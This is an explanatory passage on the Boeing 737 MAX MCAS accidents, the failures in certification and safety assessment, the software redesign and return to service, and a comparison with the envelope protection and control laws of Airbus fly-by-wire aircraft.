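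In a separate study of combined failures, Boeing analysed what it considered the worst case for the angle-of-attack system, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing already considered this case catastrophic, so it did not update the study when it added MCAS. It also did not analyse the failure of one sensor alone, because it reasoned that the worst case covered it. But a double failure was extremely unlikely, and MCAS had made the much more likely single failure dangerous too.

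### MCAS grew, but the paperwork did not

Manufacturers often adjust control software during flight tests, because it is hard to predict by analysis alone how an aircraft will behave near a stall. Raising the MCAS limit was not unusual in itself, but an adjustment can invalidate an earlier safety assessment, and this one more than quadrupled how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in a single activation.

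Boeing reviewed the hazard rating after the change but did not update the full safety assessment of the stabilizer system. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the assessment covered the software requirements only up to Revision C, which contained just the high-speed function. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented analysis of risks or failures for MCAS after Revision C. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment also omitted the low-speed extension.

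Boeing briefed the FAA's flight-test staff on the change before the certification flights and sent the agency an updated description of the flight control system. But according to KNKT, the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change, because the revised analysis was missing from the stabilizer document. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had spread the information about MCAS over many documents and given it to separate groups, which made its significance hard to see.

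Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the Boeing 767 already had a function of that name. The panel disagreed because the two versions differed in important ways, both in what they did and in how they worked. It also thought Boeing used its hazard assessments to document a finished design, when it should have used them to shape the design. The FAA received the assessment too late to affect MCAS, and only as a summary that left out important assumptions.

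Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, under a system called Organization Designation Authorization. The FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40 per cent of the MAX's certification plans, and later delegated more. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which did not object to delegation itself, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate, and suggested that a shortage of specialists may have contributed. It also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

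### Why the manual left MCAS out

Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to need no more than Level B training for the MAX. The FAA has five levels of training for the differences between related aircraft, from A, which can consist of reading, to E, which requires a full flight simulator or an aircraft. Level B allows lectures or computer lessons, followed by a test. In May 2013, the MAX's chief project engineer listed the addition of MCAS as a concern for keeping training at Level B.

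The next month, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim and keep the name MCAS for internal use. The description was technically accurate. According to the House committee, their reason was that if they emphasised a new function "there may be greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who represented the FAA's interests in certification approved the plan. Boeing later told the committee that the team had simply decided to keep the name MCAS, but this omits the agreement to describe it differently to outsiders.

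On 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved extending MCAS to lower speeds. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the operations manual and training material. The official agreed, unaware that MCAS had changed. The House committee could not determine whether Forkner knew of the change when he made the request.

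According to KNKT, Boeing justified the removal by saying that MCAS worked in the background without crew input, that crews were not expected to encounter it in normal operation, and that existing procedures would apply if it malfunctioned. Boeing also cited FAA rules, which exclude from the flight manual any information that is not directly related to airworthiness or is outside the crew's control. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, told Congress that the aim was to avoid giving pilots more information than was useful.

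A manual should include any fact that would change what a pilot does, even if it is otherwise kept short because pilots cannot learn every detail of an airliner's software. A pilot who knew that a short press of the trim switch would restart MCAS would have had a reason to hold the switch until the aircraft was fully in trim. Boeing and the FAA did not consider this kind of failure when they discussed the manual.

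In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a federal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency's training evaluators about MCAS. In November 2025, a federal judge dismissed the charge at the Justice Department's request.

### What the reviews asked for

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations, all to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reconsider every MAX safety assessment that assumed the pilots would act immediately and correctly, taking into account all the warnings that would accompany the failure. Boeing should then change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB wanted manufacturers to do the same for all other American-certified airliners, and the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem. It also wanted two things developed and made mandatory: validated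 methods of testing assumptions about pilots, and cockpit systems that show a crew which problem to deal with first.

The NTSB cites a 2002 joint study by the FAA and the industry that had already noted this gap, finding that the available ways of assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

A month later, the Joint Authorities Technical Review went further, saying that designers should remove a hazard, or limit it through the design, before relying on pilots to deal with it. Boeing's own instructions for safe design set the same order, and the panel found that Boeing had not followed them with MCAS. It also recommended that the FAA examine every major hazard that depends mainly on the crew's response, to see whether it could be catastrophic. This is probably its most useful recommendation, because it addresses the step at which the MCAS analysis failed.

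The panel and KNKT both stress that following the rules does not guarantee safety. KNKT found that the reliance on one sensor met all certification requirements, given the incorrect assumptions about pilots. The House committee's Democratic staff concluded from this that the regulatory system itself was "fundamentally flawed". They blamed Boeing for faulty assumptions and a lack of openness, and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight. Republicans on the committee called the staff's report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. This objection is a reason for caution about the harsher judgements, but the emails and test records come from Boeing. The staff themselves wrote that it was difficult to know whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone by removing MCAS from the manuals.

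The FAA had a chance to correct the analysis between the two crashes. After the Lion Air accident, it used its standard method to estimate the risk to the MAX fleet, and its review board found that the risk required immediate action. The FAA then warned foreign authorities and issued the directive that referred pilots to the runaway stabilizer checklist. The aircraft kept flying, so its safety still depended mainly on the pilots' response.

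At KNKT's rough rate of one failure in a million flight hours, a fleet of 250 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have a false activation about every 16 months. The FAA might have had about that long after the first accident, but the next false activation came in less than five months. The House committee's staff titled their discussion of the FAA's risk analysis "Gambling with the Public's Safety". The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA review how it analyses risk and chooses interim measures after a fatal accident.

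### Should a well-trained crew have coped?

Koenig and Krisher reported in *Safety board* Boeing's view that the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and fix it with a longstanding procedure. The crew of Lion Air 043 landed safely without having heard of MCAS, which is evidence for this view. Every airliner also depends on its pilots to deal with some failures. If an engine fails just after take-off, for instance, the aircraft is safe only if the crew responds correctly.

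Pilots practise engine failures regularly in simulators, but Boeing's course for moving to the MAX covered neither MCAS nor the runaway stabilizer procedure. The design is hard to defend by pointing to well-trained crews when Boeing had tried to keep their training to a minimum.

The certification rules also set a lower standard for pilots than Boeing's argument does. They require that a crew be able to counter such a failure without exceptional skill or strength. KNKT notes that the test pilots who demonstrate compliance usually have exceptional skill and experience, although they train to imitate an average pilot and airline pilots took part in some of the evaluations. A test pilot also knows which failure is coming. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would, and that the NTSB's recommendations did not depend on analyzing the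 pilots' actions.

A safety analysis has to estimate how often crews would save the aircraft, not just whether a good crew could. If false activations occurred as often as the major rating allowed, crews could lose the aircraft in at most one of every 10,000 activations and stay within the limit for a catastrophe. At the lower rate of sensor failures recorded on older 737s, they could lose it in about one of every 50. Three crews faced the failure, and two lost the aircraft. Three flights are too few to measure how often crews would fail, but they make even one in 50 very hard to believe.

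## How MCAS was redesigned

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020, after Boeing rewrote the MCAS software. The new version still moves the stabilizer nose-down when the angle of attack is high, at the same rate (0.27 degrees per second) and by the same maximum amount (2.5 degrees). The changes restrict when MCAS can act and prevent its movements from accumulating.

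### Safety that does not depend on a fast crew

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA studied the recorder data from flight 043 and concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the fault could diagnose it and handle it with existing procedures. One crew with a third pilot in the cockpit was limited evidence for that conclusion. After the second crash, the agency required that safe flight not depend on "the timeliness of the flightcrew performing a non-normal procedure" (a checklist for a fault) following any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system.

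Pilots still have to fly the aircraft and should run the checklist, but the aircraft must stay controllable even if they take minutes to reach the right page. A design now fails this requirement if a delay of a few seconds could be catastrophic, as in Boeing's 2012 simulator session, no matter how quickly its engineers expect pilots to react.

The FAA listed seven safety items that Boeing, the sensor's manufacturer or the airlines had to address.

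| Item | Flaw | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One false sensor reading could activate MCAS | The computers compare both sensors |
| 2 | The pilot's own trimming reset MCAS | MCAS activates once per high-angle event |
| 3 | Each movement added to the last, wherever the stabilizer was | A limit on total movement preserves enough elevator for control |
| 4 | Crews could not manage the trim and the warnings together | Eight new or revised procedures, and more training |
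| 5 | AOA DISAGREE worked only with an optional gauge | The message works on every MAX |
| 6 | A rare computer fault could also drive the stabilizer | The two flight control computers check each other |
| 7 | Nobody caught the miscalibrated sensor | The repair manual adds an independent final check, and airlines had to test both sensors before flying again |

### Comparing the two sensors

Each flight control computer now receives readings from both angle-of-attack sensors and compares them once the flaps are up. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS and Speed Trim shut down for the rest of the flight. A master caution and a SPEED TRIM FAIL light on the overhead panel come on, but the crew does not have to do anything.

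The threshold has to allow for some disagreement, because sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage never agree exactly, owing to mechanical tolerances and brief differences in the airflow. A much lower threshold would shut MCAS down needlessly, and a much higher one would let it act on larger sensor errors. In both accidents the sensors disagreed by far more than the threshold, by 21 degrees on Lion Air 610 and almost 60 on Ethiopian 302.

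When the sensors agree to within 5.5 degrees, the computer uses the middle value of the left reading, the right reading and the value it used last time. If the left sensor reads 9 degrees, the right reads 5 and the last value was 4, it uses 5. Boeing added this step to deal with a sensor whose reading oscillates. While the angle is rising, the computer follows the lower sensor, so a sensor that reads a few degrees too high cannot set off MCAS by itself. For the same reason, MCAS acts late if one sensor reads a few degrees too low.

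If a sensor's electrical circuit fails, the unit that processes its signal marks the reading as invalid, and MCAS can still run on the other sensor alone. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and could cause only one activation. The argument is reasonable, since the computers have already identified the bad sensor, which they could not do on either accident flight.

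### One activation and a limit on the total

MCAS can now activate only when the angle of attack rises from below the threshold to above it while the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand. It cannot act again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold. Pressing a thumb switch pauses MCAS but no longer resets it. If the angle is still increasing when the pilot releases the switch, MCAS may continue, but only with what remains of its original allowance. If a pilot interrupts it after 1 degree, it can add at most another 1.5 degrees, however many times the pilot presses the switch.

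In the earlier worked example, three cycles, each with an MCAS activation and a three-second correction, took the trim from 6.0 units to 0.6. With the new logic, the same three corrections would leave it at 5.3, because MCAS would subtract its 2.5 degrees only once.

When the angle of attack falls again, MCAS reverses only the stabilizer movement it has made since the pilot last trimmed, so the stabilizer returns to the pilot's setting.

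Boeing also added a limit on stabilizer movement. If the stabilizer's position differs by a set amount from where it was when MCAS first activated, the computer shuts down MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose the amount so that a pilot can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone, without the thumb switches or the cutout switches. The reference position resets after one minute on autopilot or five minutes of hand flying below the MCAS threshold, so widely separated activations do not count together. The FAA does not expect the limit ever to be needed.

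Pulling back on the column still does not stop MCAS. But the computer can now bypass the column switch only when the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. The software also duplicates the switch's function for other automatic trim.

### The Lion Air fault under the new logic

| Moment on flight 610 | What happened | What the revised system would do |
|---|---|---|
| After lift-off | Stick shaker and disagreeing airspeeds, with no AOA DISAGREE message | The same warnings, plus AOA DISAGREE |
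| 23:22:33, flaps up | MCAS trims from 6.1 to 3.8 units | The comparison finds 21 degrees of difference and shuts MCAS down |
| Captain trims nose-up | Releasing the switch resets MCAS | The stabilizer stays where he puts it |
| 23:25:27, flaps up again | MCAS begins 26 more activations | MCAS remains off |

Even before the comparison shut it down, MCAS would probably not have acted, because the false reading was already high when the flaps came up and so could not have triggered it by rising from a low angle to a high one. If both safeguards had failed, MCAS could have moved the trim from 6.1 units to 3.6, and the captain's corrections would then have restored it permanently.

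The same logic would have kept MCAS off on Ethiopian 302. It would not have reduced that aircraft's thrust, and the crews on both flights would still have had a shaking column and conflicting instruments. The FAA judged that losing control of the trim was by far the largest part of the workload and the only effect that prevented a safe landing. Crews of older 737s without MCAS had dealt with similar sensor failures, which supports this judgement.

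The new system might also have stopped flight 610 from leaving with the bad sensor. When it shuts down, it stores a fault record for maintenance, and the AOA DISAGREE alert leads engineers to measure the sensor's angle. The engineer in Jakarta had neither the record nor the alert after flight 043.

### One computer checking the other

Comparing sensors protects against false data, but a computer can also produce a wrong command from correct data. Certification tests in Boeing's engineering simulator revealed such a failure in the flight control computers. A fault in a single integrated circuit, for instance, could cause false trim commands. The FAA considered the failure extremely remote, but its outcome depended on whether a pilot intervened in time, so Boeing had to change the design to account for it.

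Both computers now calculate the trim command continuously. If one computer's output differs from the other's calculation for a total of one second, the computer that detects the difference takes over and blocks the other's commands. At the MCAS trim rate, the stabilizer moves about a quarter of a degree in that time. The standby computer uses the same sensor data as the active one for this check, so the check can catch a faulty calculation but not a false sensor reading, which would lead both computers to the same wrong command. Airlines could previously carry passengers with one of the computers out of service, but the FAA now requires both to work.

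The review also found that the trim motor's wires ran too close together to meet a 2007 rule. Boeing rerouted them in 12 areas of the aircraft to prevent a short circuit from creating another hazard.

### What pilots now see, read and practise

The AOA DISAGREE alert keeps its 10-degree threshold but now stays on below 400 feet, where the old software could blank it. MCAS shuts down at a smaller difference between the sensors, so a 7-degree difference, for example, would turn on SPEED TRIM FAIL but not AOA DISAGREE, the alert that names the sensors. The missing alert should matter more to the engineers than to the pilots.

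The Airspeed Unreliable checklist gives crews a way to find a reliable airspeed without the tables that were little help on Lion Air 610, and the AOA DISAGREE checklist now directs them to it. The Runaway Stabilizer checklist covers stabilizer movement that is continuous or inappropriate for the flight conditions, which fits repeated MCAS activations. It also makes controlling speed with the thrust levers a memory item and notes that the trim wheel is easier to turn at lower speed, both of which were advice the crew of Ethiopian 302 needed.

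Boeing and the FAA tested the new design with four airline crews in a simulator. Each crew flew at least four of seven scenarios, which included a 40-degree sensor error and a vane that broke off during take-off. Unlike Boeing's original tests, these presented the fault and the warnings together. Four crews are too few to show how often pilots would make a serious mistake, but the redesign gives pilots much more time to correct one.

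FAA evaluators who examined an early version of the software decided that pilots needed only ground training. But after further changes, the FAA evaluated the training again with regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union, and required a simulator session. In it, pilots practise handling an MCAS activation near a stall, a false high angle-of-attack reading on take-off, and a runaway stabilizer that they must trim by hand, turning the trim wheel together.

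Each pilot has to complete this session only once. According to the FAA, Boeing proposed the session partly because the MAX had been out of service for more than a year, and the session did not raise the training level for the differences between the MAX and the older 737. Boeing therefore still avoided more than Level B differences training, as it had originally intended, although pilots did get the simulator session it had wanted to spare them. Skills practised once will fade, which is another reason to prefer a design that does not require pilots to use them quickly.

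### What two sensors cannot settle

With two sensors, a computer can detect that they disagree but can't determine which one is right. If it chose the wrong one, MCAS would either activate falsely or fail to activate when needed. Shutting MCAS down when the sensors disagree prevents false activation, which is the more dangerous error. Comparison also fails if both sensors are wrong by about the same amount, because their readings then agree.

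Shutting MCAS down is acceptable only if the aircraft is safe without it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had not determined whether the MAX's behavior in a stall was acceptable without help from software. The FAA reports that extensive tests have since confirmed that it is, with the Speed Trim System and MCAS either on or off. The agency's training evaluators also found no difference in handling, in simulators, between the older 737 and a MAX whose MCAS had failed.

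According to the FAA, the MAX still needs MCAS to meet the rules on column force, and Boeing has not proposed a comparable replacement. The reason for keeping MCAS is therefore mainly compliance, but the same evidence makes it easier to justify switching it off.

Stall warning is harder to give up, because a pilot who is about to stall needs it. One bad sensor can therefore still shake the control columns for an entire flight, as one did for 96 minutes on Lion Air 043.

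### The dispute over silencing the stick shaker

Some foreign regulators suggested letting pilots stop a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker, a safety switch on a panel in the cockpit. The FAA agreed that stopping the false warning would be desirable but doubted the method. Six of its pilots tried it in 42 simulator test cases. They eventually reached the breaker, but they could not do so with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and it took too much of their attention away from flying. One had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker stopped the shaking but created new hazards that the crew did not detect.

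FAA guidance requires a way to suppress a false alert if it interferes with the crew's ability to fly safely. The agency rated a false stick shaker as "major" rather than "hazardous", the rating that would have required a remedy, so it concluded that the rule did not apply. Its Technical Advisory Board, set up to review the redesign, found no objective evidence for the higher rating. The FAA decided that pulling the circuit breaker to silence the stick shaker posed more risk than the noise.

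By contrast, the European regulator, EASA, explicitly allowed pilots to stop the shaker when it cleared the MAX in January 2021 (Engineering News, *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX*, 2021). EASA (2021) issued its own directive instead of adopting the American one, and included coloured caps for the breakers. The caps make a pilot less likely to pull the wrong breaker, but they do not make the right one easier to reach. The FAA's tests are good evidence against using a circuit breaker as a cockpit control, but not against giving pilots a proper switch.

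### What the advisory board left open

The board's members came from the FAA, NASA, the US Air Force and a government transport research centre. None of the FAA members had worked on the original certification. Their report, the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), found the redesign compliant and safe, provided that Boeing and the FAA resolved 11 matters, which they did. One was an error in a fault tree for a stabilizer runaway at low altitude, and Boeing had to explain how the error had occurred.

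The board named eight further tasks that did not have to be complete before the MAX returned. Four were still open in November 2020:

- giving the IAS DISAGREE alert an appropriate priority among the other warnings
- deciding whether the checklist for inoperative trim should tell pilots to disconnect the autothrottle
- working out with other countries what training pilots need
- considering special training on trim for pilots of all airliners

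The board reasoned that these tasks went beyond MCAS and mostly applied to the older 737 too, which had flown more than 190 million hours without MCAS. That is a fair reason not to delay the MAX, but both accident crews had trouble sorting out their warnings, and on Ethiopian 302 the engines stayed near take-off thrust. The redesign makes such problems less dangerous but does not solve them.

The redesign also leaves the trim wheel unchanged. The board accepted Boeing's analysis that turning it does not require exceptional strength within the certified flight envelope, and the FAA flew tests to confirm that pilots could trim by hand after the worst failures in the safety analysis. These findings need not conflict with the evidence from Ethiopian 302, because the new software should prevent MCAS from creating such a large mistrim at high speed. But the assurance that pilots can trim by hand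 depends on how complete the safety analysis's list of failures is.

Boeing still produced most of the evidence. The FAA analysed more than 4,000 hours of the company's flight and simulator testing and did about 50 hours of its own. The FAA answers doubts about independence by saying that it delegated none of the approvals for the MCAS changes to Boeing and spent over 60,000 staff hours on the review.

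### A further source and a proper switch

EASA also wanted another source of angle-of-attack data. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) quotes the agency saying that Boeing had committed, "at our insistence", to enhance the aircraft further in the medium term. Boeing has since developed what it calls an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which the FAA describes as synthetic.

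A synthetic angle of attack is one that a computer calculates from other measurements instead of reading from a vane. In wings-level flight through still air, the computer can subtract the angle of the aircraft's path from the angle of its nose. If the nose points 10 degrees up and the aircraft is climbing at 6 degrees, the angle of attack is about 4 degrees, so a vane that reads 25 must be wrong. Wind and manoeuvres complicate the calculation, but it still works if a bird strike breaks off a vane. A computer can use this estimate to help decide which of two disagreeing vanes to trust.

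American law now requires this system or an equivalent. After the accidents, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which tightened the rules for safety assessments and set a deadline for meeting a modern standard for cockpit alerts. The MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions, had not been certified as the deadline approached. According to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*, Congress exempted them in December 2022 but required improvements to the whole MAX fleet in return.

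The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes what the 2022 law requires. Besides the synthetic system, every MAX must have a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, so pilots will no longer need to pull a circuit breaker. Boeing must pay for the changes, according to the FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*.

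The exemption left the MAX with an alerting system based on that of the older 737. The FAA had defended it by citing more than 170 million flight hours on the earlier aircraft. But a master caution only shows pilots where in the cockpit to find the details, and on Ethiopian 302 the crew did not read those details out for four minutes. The new switch will make a false alarm easier to bear, but it will not show a crew which of several warnings matters most.

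The deadlines in the 2022 law depended on the MAX 10. The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring updates to its flight-control software and crew alerting (FAA, 2026). It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, completing approval of all four MAX models (Haynes, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX 10 secures FAA certification*). Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, expects deliveries to begin in 2027.

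*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the newly certified design includes the enhanced angle-of-attack system. From October 2027, the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any MAX without the required enhancements. Airlines have until October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash, to retrofit the aircraft they already fly.

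## Airbus hard limits and what the pilot cannot command

The hard limits on an Airbus A320 are part of the flight computers' normal mode, which Airbus calls normal law and has kept on its later fly-by-wire airliners. The limits apply only while the computers have enough working equipment and enough air data that they accept as valid.

### What the sidestick asks for

On a 737, pulling the column moves the elevator. On an Airbus, pulling the sidestick asks for a change in the flight path, and the computers work out how far to move the elevator. Niedermeier and Lambregts, in *Fly-by-Wire Augmented Manual Control*, describe the quantity behind this command, known as C* ("C-star"). It combines the extra load the pilot feels with the rate at which the nose rises:

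C* = Δn + (V₀ / g) × q

Here Δn is the load above 1 G at the pilot's seat, q is the pitch rate, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and V₀ is a fixed speed of about 240 knots. With this V₀, a pitch rate of one degree per second counts the same as 0.22 G of load. In a steady pull-up, the two terms are equal at 240 knots, with pitch rate counting for more below that speed and load counting for more above it. Airbus uses a variant in which the weighting changes with airspeed.

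When the pilot lets go of the stick, it commands no extra load and no pitch rate, so the aircraft roughly keeps its flight path. A function called autotrim then moves the stabilizer until the elevator returns to neutral, and the pilot has no steady force to trim away.

This arrangement removes a natural safeguard. A conventional aircraft trimmed for 250 knots tends to return to 250 knots, and the pilot has to keep pulling to fly slower. Under C*, the aircraft holds its path while the speed drifts, and the pilot cannot feel the drift through the stick. American rules require the pull force to increase as the aircraft slows, and rules of this kind led Boeing to add MCAS. As Niedermeier and Lambregts explain, Airbus met the intent of the American rules by using the protections to restore speed stability at the edges of the flight envelope. The hard limits therefore partly replace the speed stability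 that C* removes.

### The limits in figures

The FAA (2014) set out most of the limits for the A350 when it approved the aircraft's load limiter. The speed figure comes from a separate FAA document on the same aircraft.

| Quantity | Limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load, flaps retracted | +2.5 G to −1 G |
| Load, flaps extended | +2 G to 0 G |
| Pitch | 30 degrees nose-up, 15 degrees nose-down |
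| Bank | 67 degrees, or 45 degrees above the maximum operating speed |
| Speed, stick fully forward | 10 knots below the design dive speed |

The load figures are the minimum the FAA would accept. Airliners with mechanical controls had never needed such a rule, because over much of the flight envelope their pilots could pull hard enough to exceed the design load. Once software set the limit, the FAA had to make sure it was not too low.

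The bank limit matches the load limit, since a level turn at 67 degrees of bank takes about 2.5 G. Beyond 33 degrees, the aircraft rolls back towards 33 when the pilot releases the stick, so a steeper turn requires continuous input. Above the maximum operating speed, the computers add a nose-up command that overrides the pilot's forward stick input, and if the pilot lets go, the aircraft slows below that speed.

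The angle-of-attack limit has no single value, because the stalling angle depends on the flaps and the Mach number.

### A full pull towards the stall

Suppose an A320 is flying level with autothrust off and the engines at idle. As it slows, the computers raise the nose to hold the flight path, and autotrim adjusts the stabilizer to match. According to Code7700's *Airbus Control Laws*, which draws on an Airbus training manual, this continues until the aircraft reaches an angle of attack called alpha prot, where autotrim stops. The top of a black and amber strip on the airspeed scale marks the corresponding speed.

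From here the stick commands angle of attack directly. If the pilot leaves it alone, the aircraft holds alpha prot, descending if it has to. If the pilot pulls, the angle increases in proportion to the pull and reaches its maximum, alpha max, when the stick is fully back:

commanded angle = alpha prot + s × (alpha max − alpha prot)

where s runs from 0 with the stick released to 1 with it fully back. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), its report on the A320 that ditched in the Hudson River, gives values of 14.5 degrees for alpha prot and 17.5 for alpha max shortly before touchdown. With those values, a half pull would ask for 16 degrees.

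As the pilot pulls back on the stick, a third threshold, alpha floor, triggers full take-off thrust, even if the pilot has disengaged the automatic thrust and left the levers at idle. If the pilot holds the stick back, the aircraft then flies at alpha max at that thrust.

Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) explains that test crews first find the stalling angle in flight and then set the three thresholds. Alpha max is generally a little below the angle that gives the most lift, so the pilot gives up some lift for a margin against the stall. At high Mach numbers, buffeting sets the limit. Airbus' *Tuning Angle of Attack Protections at High Mach Number* (2023) says the maximum angle is where mild buffeting begins, well before the buffeting is strong enough to deter a crew.

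Airbus tells pilots to rely on this protection when they need to avoid terrain or another aircraft, and to apply full back stick "without any limitation". It also tells them to start the stall recovery immediately if a stall warning sounds, because the computers may have left normal law. Full back stick is the best escape manoeuvre in normal law, but without the protection it can stall the aircraft. Pilots therefore have to know which law they are in, possibly when they have the least time to check.

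### Three sources and a vote

The A320 has three angle-of-attack vanes and three air-data units, so its computers can identify the sensor that disagrees with the others, which the redesigned MCAS cannot do. If three vanes read 5, 6 and 27 degrees, the computers can reject the 27 and use the other two. They would have rejected the sensor on Lion Air 610, which read 21 degrees too high, in the same way.

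After the computers reject one source, they have two left. If those two disagree, the A320 is in the same position as the redesigned MAX, and the computers have to stop relying on both.

Voting rejects the reading that differs from the others, which may be the correct one. This matters mainly because one cause can disable several sensors in the same way. On an A320 test flight in 2008, described by Niedermeier and Lambregts, two vanes had frozen in place, and the computers rejected the third, which was working. If sensors failed independently, at KNKT's rough rate of one failure in a million sensor hours, the chance that two of three would fail in the same hour would be about three in a trillion, far below the limit for a catastrophic failure.

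### From normal law to direct law

According to Airbus, the protections remain available after any single failure but can be lost after certain combinations of failures. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* lists failures that can cause the computers to change to a simpler control law, including faults in flight control computers or air-data units and the loss of two hydraulic systems or both engines.

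| Law | What the stick commands in pitch | Protections | Trim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Flight path, then angle of attack near the stall | All | Automatic |
| Alternate | Flight path | Load limit remains, others weaker or absent | Automatic |
| Direct | Elevator position | None | By hand |

On the A320, lowering the landing gear in alternate law switches the flight controls to direct law. If all the computers fail, the pilots can still use the rudder and the trim wheel to hold the aircraft steady while they try to restore the computers.

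Airbus drops the limits in alternate law because they work properly only when the data are correct. If the computers register an angle of attack of 20 degrees when it is really 4, a hard limit will lower the nose and prevent the pilot from raising it. Alternate law avoids this by returning authority to the pilot when the computers can no longer establish which data are right. It does not help when false data pass the vote, because the computers then stay in normal law.

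In that case the crew has to force the change to alternate law by switching off two of the three air-data units with buttons on the overhead panel, which leaves the computers with no second source for comparison. The A320 has no dedicated switch for alternate law, so the crew must know that this method works and recognise when they need it. Like the cutout switches on the MAX, it lets pilots overrule the automation only if they use it in time.

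Losing normal law also adds work when something has already gone wrong, because pilots who are used to autotrim have to start trimming again in direct law. In a simulator study that Niedermeier and Lambregts cite, the test pilots expected this change to be harder for pilots accustomed to a C* aircraft than for those who trim routinely.

Since 2020, Airbus has been upgrading its older fly-by-wire models so that the autopilot can continue after some sensor failures and more protections remain in alternate law. It has also added a backup airspeed, calculated from the angle of attack, the aircraft's weight and the load factor. Crews should therefore need to take over less often, but the computers have to identify correctly which of the remaining data are sound.

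### Why Airbus limits the pilot

Airbus mainly argues that a hard limit lets the pilot use the whole flight envelope immediately. A pilot escaping from terrain can pull the stick to the stop and rely on the computers to keep the aircraft within its limits. Without a limiter, the pilot has to judge how hard to pull to clear the terrain without stalling or overloading the aircraft. The FAA similarly suggested that A350 pilots may feel freer to use full stick if they know the limiter protects the structure.

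The second argument is that pilots lose control of protected aircraft less often. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people. None of the accidents involved a fly-by-wire aircraft. Even if fly-by-wire aircraft had made only a tenth of the flights, and had faced the same risk as other aircraft, the chance of finding none among the 27 accidents would have been about 6 per cent. Two fly-by-wire aircraft stalled and crashed soon after that count, the A320 with the frozen vanes and an Air France A330 over the Atlantic in 2009. In both cases sensor failures had kept the angle-of-attack protection from working, so neither accident shows that a pilot can stall an aircraft while the protection is working.

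Airbus also compares generations of airliners. Its third generation has electronic displays and better navigation, while its fourth adds fly-by-wire controls with envelope protection. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives a rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents 91 per cent lower in the fourth generation than in the third. Airbus' *Accident Rates* adds that the fourth generation had made 293 million flights by the end of 2025 and had no fatal accident of this kind in the last decade. (The 89 per cent reduction that Airbus also cites is for accidents that destroyed the aircraft or damaged it beyond economic repair.)

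The difference is large, but several things besides hard limits contribute to it:

- The fourth generation also includes the 777 and 787 with their soft limits, although Airbus aircraft made 79 per cent of its flights in 2025.
- Airbus itself credits better training, regulation and safety culture with part of the long-term improvement.
- Airbus counts only flights carrying passengers, cargo or mail. This excludes the A320 that stalled in 2008, which was on an acceptance flight.
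- The loss-of-control category leaves out accidents caused primarily by a system failure. If a faulty protection flew an aircraft into the ground, the accident could fall into a different category.

The 737 MAX counts as third-generation, although it is newer than many A320s. The effect of its two accidents on the comparison depends on whether Airbus classed them as loss of control or as system failures.

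Runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, give a rough idea of how much the other improvements matter. Flight envelope protection is not designed to prevent them, yet their fatal accident rate was 60 per cent lower in the fourth generation. If general improvements had also reduced loss-of-control accidents by 60 per cent, the fourth generation's rate would still be more than three quarters lower than those improvements alone would explain. This calculation is crude, because Airbus attributes part of the fall in runway excursions to other new technology. Still, the 91 per cent difference in loss of control is hard to explain unless envelope protection contributed substantially.

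### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320, struck a flock of Canada geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain ditched in the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries. The NTSB's report shows in unusual detail how a hard limit affected a pilot who needed as much lift as he could get.

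A double engine failure can end normal law, but the captain had almost immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail with its own generator. When the first officer later switched off the left engine to try restarting it, its core speed fell to 39 per cent, below the roughly 54 per cent its generator needed. The auxiliary unit therefore probably helped keep normal law available until touchdown.

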